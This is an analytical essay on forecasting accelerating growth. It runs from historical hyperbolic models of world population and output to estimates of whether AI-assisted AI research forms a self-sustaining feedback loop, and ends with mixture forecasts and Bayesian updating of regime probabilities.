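World population stayed above the hyperbolic curve for almost two decades after its growth rate fell below the curve's, so the totals gave no warning that the forecast would fail. In 1960 the population was 7 percent larger than the curve predicted and was growing at about 2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent on the curve. Both the population and its growth rate were still above the curve's values in 1970, but the growth rate fell below in the mid-1970s. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The population was still ahead, but it was growing at 1.8 percent a year and would have needed to grow at 2.5 percent to keep pace with the curve.

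Statistical tests would not have settled the matter either. With data up to 1990, Kremer found a break in 1970 when he weighted all periods equally, but little evidence of one when he gave less weight to short, noisy periods. He believed the slowdown was real mainly because he knew that it came from rising incomes, unlike earlier dips, which had come from wars and epidemics.

A forecaster could have learned much more by splitting growth into births and deaths. Even populations with very large families rarely have more than about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so after subtracting deaths, growth can hardly exceed 4 percent a year. The hyperbola's growth rate reaches 4 percent in 2002. Anyone could therefore have calculated in 1960 that the hyperbola would fail at least 25 years before the date when it predicts an infinite population, and critics at the time objected that populations cannot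 grow that fast.

The split would also have shown that growth had recently accelerated because vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides had reached poor countries within a few years and cut their death rates. Death rates can fall from high to low only once, and the world's was then below 20 per 1,000, so even eliminating death would have added less than two percentage points to growth.

Evidence on births was mixed in 1960. Families in rich countries had been shrinking since the nineteenth century, and Japan's birth rate had halved in the ten years after 1947, but the United States was in the middle of a baby boom. By 1970 that boom was over, and families were also getting smaller in South Korea and Taiwan. A forecaster in 1970 had good reason to expect population growth to slow within a few decades, but not enough evidence to say in which decade.

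### Output estimates for the distant past

Once higher output no longer led people to have more children, population became a poor measure of what humanity could produce. Researchers testing whether growth in general was hyperbolic turned to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman also considers it a better guide than population to the capacity for innovation.

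For most of history, however, the output record is not an independent check on the population record, because the output figures are population figures multiplied by an assumed income. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present*, took his population series from Kremer. He tried two methods for estimating income before 1820. One held income constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 and let it grow steadily elsewhere, and the other inferred it from population growth. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people at $400 each, or $1.6 billion.

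The population figures come largely from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roman and Chinese censuses support some of their estimates for dates after 200 BC, but the earlier ones are based on archaeology. Roodman quotes their assurance that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They estimate that 170 million people were alive in the year 1. The 1960 curve gives 95 million for that year, although its typical error on the data it was fitted to was 7 percent. Two respectable sets of estimates can evidently differ by far more than the error of a curve fitted to either.

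### Hanson's exponential modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks history looks more like a few exponential periods than one accelerating curve, with each period growing much faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he calls these periods growth modes, which are regimes in the sense used here. He fitted two versions of this model to two million years of world output, mostly from DeLong's series.

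| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, with gradual transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple sum treats output as the total of separate exponentials, one for each mode. A new mode starts small, grows faster than the rest and eventually dominates. This version needed a fourth exponential to fit the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Hanson found it hard to interpret. In the version he prefers, neighbouring modes can help or replace each other, so transitions can be sharp or slow. Farming replaced hunting quickly, but the change to industry was so gradual that the new mode would not overtake the old one until 2020.

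The two versions of the modes fitted the data with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent. The best hyperbola had an error of 10 percent and became infinite in 2004. The comparison somewhat favored the modes, since each version has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three.

To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth about as much as earlier modes had. In his preferred version, farming grew nearly 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. A similar jump would shorten a doubling time of 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The simple sum has smaller jumps among its later modes, so its estimates run from about 3 weeks to 4 years. Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years (Hanson, 1998). In the final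 version, he expected one measured in days (Hanson, 2000).

The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted through as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth of the industrial part of the economy moves the date to 2067 or 2075. All these estimates rest on two transitions and a comparison with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years.

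Hanson also tested his method on data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in DeLong's preferred series, while the version with gradual transitions predicted 22-fold. The simple sum's result is impressive, but Hanson chose the form of the model after seeing the twentieth century. The size of the actual rise is also uncertain. Unlike DeLong's preferred series, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures make no allowance for new kinds of goods, and they show a rise of only about 19-fold.

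### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman returned to a single curve but added random shocks. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy, but shocks push output up or down, and later growth builds on the result. An early run of good luck can bring an industrial revolution forward by thousands of years. He fitted the model to output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated *b* at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent.

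The median simulated path from 2019 becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The model gives one chance in 10⁶⁹ that growth never explodes. That figure allows for random shocks and error in the parameter estimates, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong or no longer applies.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data before each date and then calculating how likely the next observation was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his simulations, which suggests that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations. Roodman acknowledges in the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), that the model does not reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

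The formula in the last section explains the size of this miss. With a *b* of 0.55 and 28 years left before it reaches infinity, the curve should grow at 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 percent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.6 percent a year. In 2019 output was still within about 6 percent of Roodman's curve, even though it was growing at little more than half the predicted rate. Population had followed a similar pattern in the late 1980s. The curve predicts output of about $130 trillion in 1990 prices by 2026, but even steady growth of 3.6 percent would have brought it to only $94 trillion. Starting the same formula from the actual growth rate moves the date at which output becomes infinite to around 2070.

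Roodman does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the long-run record points to instability rather than to any particular date, and that future growth could speed up, fall or do both.

### A long acceleration or a single jump

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) tests the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century, and finds very little evidence for it. The growth rate clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump fits the data at least as well as the end of a long hyperbola. Garfinkel traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in McEvedy and Jones's atlas.

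Kremer's good fit is less informative than it looks, and his own numbers show why. A straight line in which the population growth rate rises 0.52 percentage points per billion people implies how long each stage of growth should have taken.

| Growth in population | Time implied by the line | Time in Kremer's data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million to 170 million (10,000 BC to year 1) | 47,000 years | 10,000 years |
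| 170 million to 545 million (year 1 to 1600) | 770 years | 1,600 years |
| 545 million to 2.5 billion (1650 to 1950) | 270 years | 300 years |

The line fits only the last stage. It still explains 92 percent of the variation because growth before 1600 was so close to zero that even large proportional errors barely affect that figure. A lower *b* does not solve the problem, because the growth rate rose with population as if *b* were about 0.3 between the first two stages and about 1.4 between the last two. A jump after 1600 would produce that pattern.

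One good reply is that the second stage includes the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and without them growth would have been faster and the later jump smaller. Roodman made another in a comment on Garfinkel's post, arguing that what matters is whether *b* is above 0, not whether it equals 1, because any positive value eventually produces an explosion. He is right about the mathematics, but a positive average over 12,000 years could still come from one or two jumps.

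Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, takes a position in between. His model of ideas and fertility produces a feedback loop between population and ideas, but to match the population record he had to add outside changes, most importantly an increase in the share of output that went to inventors. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky likewise finds the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration. He considers it undisputed only that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than in the much longer periods before it.

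Ron Nielsen, whose plots of 1/x the last section described, argues that population and output followed long hyperbolic paths, with neither a Malthusian stagnation nor a takeoff at the Industrial Revolution. He also argues that both have recently moved to slower paths. Most economic historians reject the first claim. According to Kremer, income per person grew by about 0.5 percent a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2 percent by its end. A change of that kind is easy to miss in Nielsen's plots.

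### Growth since 1950 and the chance of another acceleration

The next table gives the yearly percentage growth that each model of output implies since 1950. The actual figures come from Maddison's estimates up to 2000 and Roodman's after that.

| Period | Actual | Hanson, simple sum | Hanson, gradual transitions | Roodman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 1973 to 2000 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
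| 2000 to 2019 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Only Hanson's figures for the last period are real forecasts, because Hanson and Roodman both had the earlier data when they fitted their models. The simple sum comes closest overall because it treats the industrial era as a period of nearly constant growth. Both of Hanson's versions overestimate growth after 1973, partly because DeLong's series shows faster growth than Maddison's. In Roodman's curve, growth more than doubles over the period, while actual growth fell and then partly recovered.

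*Hyperbolic growth*, a page on the website of the writer Gwern, quotes an argument that this is a sign the fastest growth may already be over. World output grew by about 6 percent in 1965 and, three doublings later, by about 3.5 percent. With a *b* of 0.55, three doublings should have raised the growth rate from 6 percent to 19 percent. Growth in 1965 was unusually high, but starting from the average of the period would not change the direction of the result.

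Garfinkel's reading makes no numerical forecast, so it passes this test more easily than the others. A single past jump is consistent with steady growth since then and gives little reason to expect another. Kremer's model supports a new acceleration only if something replaces the broken link, so that more output again leads to more of whatever produces ideas. Hanson's modes suggest that another jump is possible, but they don't identify what would cause it.

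Davidson argues that someone who trusts none of these models should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up so much in the past. That probability depends on whether the rate of past accelerations is measured per year or per doubling of output. Two large accelerations, to farming and to industry, have occurred in about 12,000 years. At that rate per year, the chance of another before 2100 is about 1 percent. Hanson's data contain the same two accelerations in roughly 27 doublings of output. At that rate per doubling, with output doubling every 19 years, the chance is about 26 percent. Measuring by doublings is better if a larger economy gets more chances to discover a faster way of growing, which Hanson suggests as one explanation of his growth modes. If the discoveries depended on something other than the size of the economy, the past offers almost no guide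 to when the next might come.

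## Whether AI research is becoming a feedback loop

The loop between population and technology broke when higher output stopped leading to more people. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its earnings on more AI systems that do research, without waiting for children to grow up. AI developers already use their systems to write code, run experiments and suggest research ideas, so each generation of AI helps build the next.

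Many people call this recursive self-improvement. A note from METR (2026) points out that some use the term for any help AI gives to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead about a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding staff and compute.

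### Software, chips and revenue

AI can help improve itself through software, chips and revenue, and these loops run at very different speeds. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which make the next systems better at research without new hardware. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026 and two more by October, so a cycle can take as little as a month or two.

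In the chip loop, AI helps engineers design more efficient hardware. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* treats this as a separate source of acceleration. Manufacturers still have to make the chips, which can mean waiting years for a new factory.

In the revenue loop, companies earn more money from better AI and spend it on more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen inside a single company long before AI has a visible effect on GDP. They put revenue growth at AI companies at about threefold a year, but most of the money for spending comes from investors who expect future returns, not from current revenue. The limits on investment calculated earlier also apply to this loop.

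*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that forecasters have neglected how long each cycle of a feedback loop takes. It finds that infinite growth by a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if every cycle takes at least a month and produces a finite improvement, progress can keep accelerating but can't become infinite on any date. The software loop has the shortest cycle, so most of the debate is about how strong that loop is.

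### Estimates of r for AI software

If AI did all the research, the software loop would accelerate when *r*, the return to research, was above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method works if efficiency has been growing steadily. Research effort combines human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of costs.

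They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. A tripling of effort is reasonable, since staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency vary much more. For each estimate they list, the table divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth by the logarithm of 3, the assumed yearly growth in effort.

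| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole training process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The range includes values above and below 1 because efficiency and research effort grew at similar rates, and nobody has measured either rate well enough to tell which was higher. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that extra compute does not explain, but companies have published little about their models' compute since 2024. If research effort only doubled each year, every value of *r* in the table would be 58 percent higher.

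Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also start from the fall in compute needed for a given performance. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), they then raise their estimate because better algorithms also improve what AI can do with the same compute. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho examined past software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work as evidence that software progress does not accelerate without something like AI researchers to add to the research effort.

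Recent changes in how companies do research could lower these estimates. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that compute made up 5 percent of research costs and kept growing at the same rate, total effort would grow nearly fivefold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency still tripling, *r* would be about 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they did not know the cost shares and because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024.

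### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

These estimates come from years in which companies added researchers and experiments together. AI systems that do research would increase labour much faster than the number of experiments, since testing an idea often means training a model on scarce chips. How much this would speed up research depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

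Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research costs and experiments for the rest, and AI then increases labour 100-fold while the compute for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.5-fold |
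| 1 | 4.6-fold |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 16-fold |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) calls for direct tests, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and compute. Because that is expensive, they also propose using AI labour in such a test, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

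Hans Gundlach and co-authors found that much past algorithmic progress helped large models more than small ones, which is another reason to think compute matters. A company that stopped increasing its training compute might gain little from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms beyond a certain quality add nothing until the company has enough compute to use them. But researchers may have found algorithms that favor large models only because compute was growing, which gave them good reason to look for such methods. If compute stopped growing, they could look for different ones.

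The best argument against a strict bottleneck is that researchers can get more from the same compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, emphasises "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from their results. If AI had better taste than people, it could learn more from each experiment. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, also expects developers with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute. However, the group builds part of the opposing argument into its own model, in which better coding matters less and less as experiments run short of compute.

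### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues judge the whole software loop by tracing what happens when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, so each point requires about 15 percent more compute (in log terms) or an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency. If *r* is 1, a one-point improvement in AI must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent to produce the next point without growth in other inputs.

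Actual gains seem to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic engineers later said that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 percent per point. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

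Dividing the estimated gain by the required gain gives a loop strength of 0.56, before rounding. Each point of progress from other causes therefore leads to another 0.56 points through better research, which lead to a further 0.31 points, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 points. If staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, progress settles at about 2.3 times the speed it would have without the loop.

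| Loop strength | Eventual speed, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.42 | 1.7 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

So a loop can double the speed of progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar measure of a loop's strength, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. According to the paper, the strength can pass 1 before any acceleration becomes visible, and progress can be fast while it is still below 1.

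The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on *r*. At the highest value in the first table, 2.1, the same 9 percent gives a strength of about 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. At the lowest value, the strength is only 0.2. The conclusion depends just as much on the productivity figure. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which imply strengths of only 0.14 to 0.28 when *r* is 1. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call their calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

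Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain per point from what companies spend on running AI for research. Earlier studies of the trade-off between better models and more copies of the same model imply that the gain is 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes to running AI. If *r* is 1, the gain reaches the required 15 percent only if that share is at least half under the higher figure, or all research spending under the lower one. Companies have not published the share.

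Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. His September 2026 article *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. On that estimate AI would speed up progress by at most a quarter. Naam argues, among other things, that each improvement requires more research than the last. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar case, showing that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. But rising costs are compatible with any value of *r*, and they prevent an acceleration only if they rise faster than AI's contribution to research.

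The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Naam. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years by working very persistently on problems within easy reach. This comparison is a good reason to expect a burst of discoveries, but a weaker reason to expect lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may quickly exhaust the easy improvements. It may also improve only part of the research process. If AI eliminated nearly all the work in one half of a computation and left the other half unchanged, the total work would fall by only about half.

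### AI 2027 and its shrinking doublings

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of an acceleration. Its supporting model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. One version of the model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

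The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to a constant doubling time and another 40 percent to one that shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling. Under the second assumption, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite less than four years after the start.

Critics objected that this largely fixes the answer in advance. The table shows how many months it takes to reach a target horizon, before counting any speedup from AI's help with research. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months of human work, and another thought ten years.

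| Starting horizon | Target horizon | Steady doublings | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 billionths of a second | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, raising the target 80-fold adds only eight months to the forecast. Starting with an AI whose horizon is 60 billion times shorter than that of the AI of 2025 also adds only eight months. Since the forecast hardly changes when its starting data change so much, it depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and the forecasters had given no error range for the 10 percent. Early data are also a weak test of that assumption. After 15 months, the horizon is 2.5 hours with steady doublings and 3.6 hours with shrinking ones, a difference of only about half a doubling.

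The model then added AI's effect on research speed, which produced another inconsistency. Running the equations backwards implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had separately guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent.

The group argued on theoretical grounds that doubling times should shrink. If AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, which steady doublings never achieve. But METR measures the share of tasks that AI completes, not whether it outperforms people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI better than any person could still have a finite horizon. After the criticism, Lifland corrected some errors and allowed the rate of shrinking to vary. The group's December 2025 model keeps the assumption but lets users turn it off.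 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, found that steady doublings would delay the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With steady doublings about every four months, the recent pace, the date would be 2030.

The December model moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 when both versions used their middle estimates and assumed that each doubling takes less time than the last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes part of the delay to each of four changes.

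| Change | Approximate delay (years) |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 |
| A smaller speed-up from AI before it becomes a superhuman coder | 2 |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 |
| Compute for experiments as a separate input | 1 |

Part of the two-year change came from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. But a single doubling of effort raises growth only for a while, as with Moore's law. The old model also had a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

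The group also reduced its estimate of how much progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new one, it takes 1.2 times as long in the middle case if only research taste improves. On the simplest assumptions, these ratios correspond to an *r* of about 2.1 and 0.8, so the group's central estimate moved from above the threshold to below it. That estimate is very uncertain, and the doublings still get faster in 38 percent of simulations. More compute could also keep progress fast when better taste alone would not.

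Comparisons of *AI 2027* with later events have given mixed results. Naam reports that the scenario implied an 80 percent time horizon of about 11 hours by July 2026. METR measured about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in the spring. Epoch's rule of thumb, that five more points on its index double the horizon, would give GPT-6 Astra about 11 hours. That would put actual progress only about two months behind the scenario, but the 11-hour estimate is extrapolated from other benchmarks, not measured.

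According to Naam, the scenario's authors think events are following it more closely than they expected. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic arrived several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam objects that OpenAI's systems reached 80 percent success only on research tasks of about 15 minutes, one forty-fourth of the scenario's figure. Those tasks differ too much from METR's for this result to be a fair test of the time-horizon forecast. The result is a better reason to doubt that a long horizon on METR's tasks means AI can automate research.

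### More automation or faster growth

AI could do a large share of research without accelerating progress, and forecasts often address only automation or only acceleration. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast the level of automation, giving a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8 percent. These forecasts are about the growth rate, so they are compatible with Clark's.

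Most of the evidence companies published in 2026 is also about the level of automation.

| Measured by | Result | Direct evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, using its own models as raters | Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February | Automation |
| Anthropic, in a comparison of research decisions | Claude Mythos Preview chose better than people 64 percent of the time in April, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025 | Automation |
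| OpenAI, on internal research tasks | 86 percent success without human help on tasks of under 15 minutes | Automation |
| Anthropic staff, in informal polls | About 12 times as productive with the newest internal model | Individual productivity |
| METR, using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index | Progress 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before | Growth rate |

Anthropic's index shows automation rising quickly, but a forecaster still has to estimate how much this speeds up research. Suppose Claude did its 26 percent of the work alone, and researchers moved to the other 74 percent. If research required every kind of task in fixed proportions, it would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The actual effect could be smaller, since people still supervise the work Claude leads, and Naam points out that the index recorded no research tasks that Claude completed autonomously. The effect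 could also be larger if Claude did much more of the work it took over than people had done before.

According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's speed. The reported gain was twice what staff had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent requirement only if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5 on Epoch's index.

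METR's own comparison is the most direct evidence of a faster growth rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If that guess is right, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress had settled at that speed, the loop's strength would be 0.42, more than twice Naam's highest figure but less than half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

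Anthropic had concluded in September that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration. METR's central figures are consistent with this, since 1.7 is below 2, but its overall range of 1.3 to 3 times allows for a larger speed-up. Mowshowitz quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

According to Lorica, the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Epoch's public index, which covers many developers, had risen at a steady rate since early 2024, but a speed-up at one company would be hard to see there, especially if its best models were unreleased. METR's measure could instead overstate a speed-up, because it relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check, where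 AI may improve faster than in work that needs more judgment.

Other signs had been weak until the autumn. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He also suggested watching the price of compute, which should rise if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, because each chip becomes more valuable. He thought the price might have begun to rise, though ordinary shortages would also raise it.

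A growth rate that has risen once may stay at its new level. A feedback loop with a strength of 0.42 would hold progress at 1.7 times its old speed, while one with a strength above 1 would reach 1.7 and keep accelerating. A forecaster therefore needs several measurements of the speed over time to tell the two apart. Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 times in September, according to Mowshowitz, and later 1.7, before METR's 1.9 in November. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer, unreleased models, as would be expected if the rate were still rising. But METR's interval for the 1.9 extends down to 1.5, so the same data are also compatible with no change since September.

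METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Even without a bottleneck, progress could continue at the new speed. It would accelerate further only if AI's contribution to research grew faster than the research became harder, and METR's redacted report gives outsiders little evidence on this.

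## Combining several regimes into one forecast

METR's measurements at Anthropic fit both a growth rate that has risen once and one that is still rising. A forecaster can account for both possibilities by listing the regimes that might describe the coming years, giving each a probability and a range of possible start dates, and weighting the outcomes by those probabilities. Statisticians call the result a mixture. Epoch's three weighted dates for the end of fast compute growth are a simple example.

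Averaging two forecasts can favour an outcome that neither predicts. *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives an example in which recent history suggests 3 to 4 years between major breakthroughs and trend extrapolation suggests 1.5 to 2. It combines these into a forecast of 2 to 3 years, with a wider margin of error. But if one method is right, the answer is least likely to fall between 2 and 3 years. A forecaster who trusts both methods equally should instead use a mixture, with half the probability on each original range.

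### Why the median and the mean differ

Suppose a quantity now equal to 1 has been growing fourfold a year. A forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that this continues, a 30 percent chance that growth slows to twofold, and a 10 percent chance that it accelerates to eightfold. The table shows the size after five years, first if any change in growth happens immediately, and then if it is equally likely to happen at any time during those years.

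| Regime | Probability | Size if the change happens at once | Middle value if the date is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows to twofold | 30% | 32 | 181 |
| Continues at fourfold | 60% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Accelerates to eightfold | 10% | 32,768 | 5,793 |

The median of the mixture is 1,024 whether the changes happen immediately or at uncertain dates. If they happen immediately, the mean is 3,901, and 84 percent of it comes from the 10 percent chance of acceleration. No regime leads to a value near 3,901. If the forecaster raises the chance of acceleration to 15 percent and lowers the chance of continuation to 55 percent, the median stays the same but the mean rises to 5,488. Uncertain dates reduce the original mean to 1,616, because a late acceleration has less time to compound.

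The right number to use depends on the decision. An investor whose profit is proportional to the quantity needs the mean, while a planner who wants to be too high as often as too low needs the median. Both should also see the range. When the dates are uncertain, the middle 90 percent of outcomes runs from 57 to 5,793. The mean is useless if one regime is hyperbolic and could become infinite before the forecast date, because even a tiny probability of that makes the mean infinite.

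### Updating the weights after one year

Suppose the quantity then triples in the first year. A forecaster who insisted on a single regime might switch from fourfold annual growth to twofold. One observation would then cut the forecast for the next four years from 256-fold growth to 16-fold, and tests for a recent break are too weak to justify the switch.

Bayes' rule allows a smaller change. The forecaster multiplies each regime's old probability by the likelihood of the observed growth under that regime, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. If yearly growth varies randomly around the regime's rate, with a standard deviation of σ in the natural logarithm, the likelihood is proportional to

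**exp(−d² / 2σ²),**

where *d* is the logarithm of observed growth minus the logarithm of the regime's rate. For threefold growth, *d* is −0.29 if the trend continues, 0.41 if it has slowed and −0.98 if it has accelerated. With a σ of 0.25, the likelihoods are 0.516, 0.268 and 0.0005. Multiplying them by 60, 30 and 10 percent gives 0.309, 0.081 and 0.00005, so continuation now has 79 percent of the total.

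The table repeats the calculation for larger noise. It assumes that any change happens at once, and its means leave out future noise.

| σ | Typical error in a year's growth | Continues | Slows | Accelerates | Mean after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | – | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3,901 |
| 0.25 | 1.3-fold | 79% | 21% | 0.01% | 621 |
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 69% | 29% | 2% | 785 |
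| 1 | 2.7-fold | 63% | 30% | 7% | 1,330 |

Threefold growth fell short of the fourfold trend, yet the forecaster is now more confident that the trend continues, because the result counts mainly against acceleration. Threefold is also slightly closer to fourfold than to twofold on a logarithmic scale, where the halfway point is 2.83. The median falls to 768 in every row, while the mean depends on how confidently the forecaster can rule out acceleration given the noise.

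The update is much weaker if the change could come later, because one year's growth is poor evidence about a change that might come in the fourth year. With a σ of 0.25 and a change date anywhere in the five years, the same observation moves the weights only from 60, 30 and 10 percent to about 59, 32 and 8 percent.

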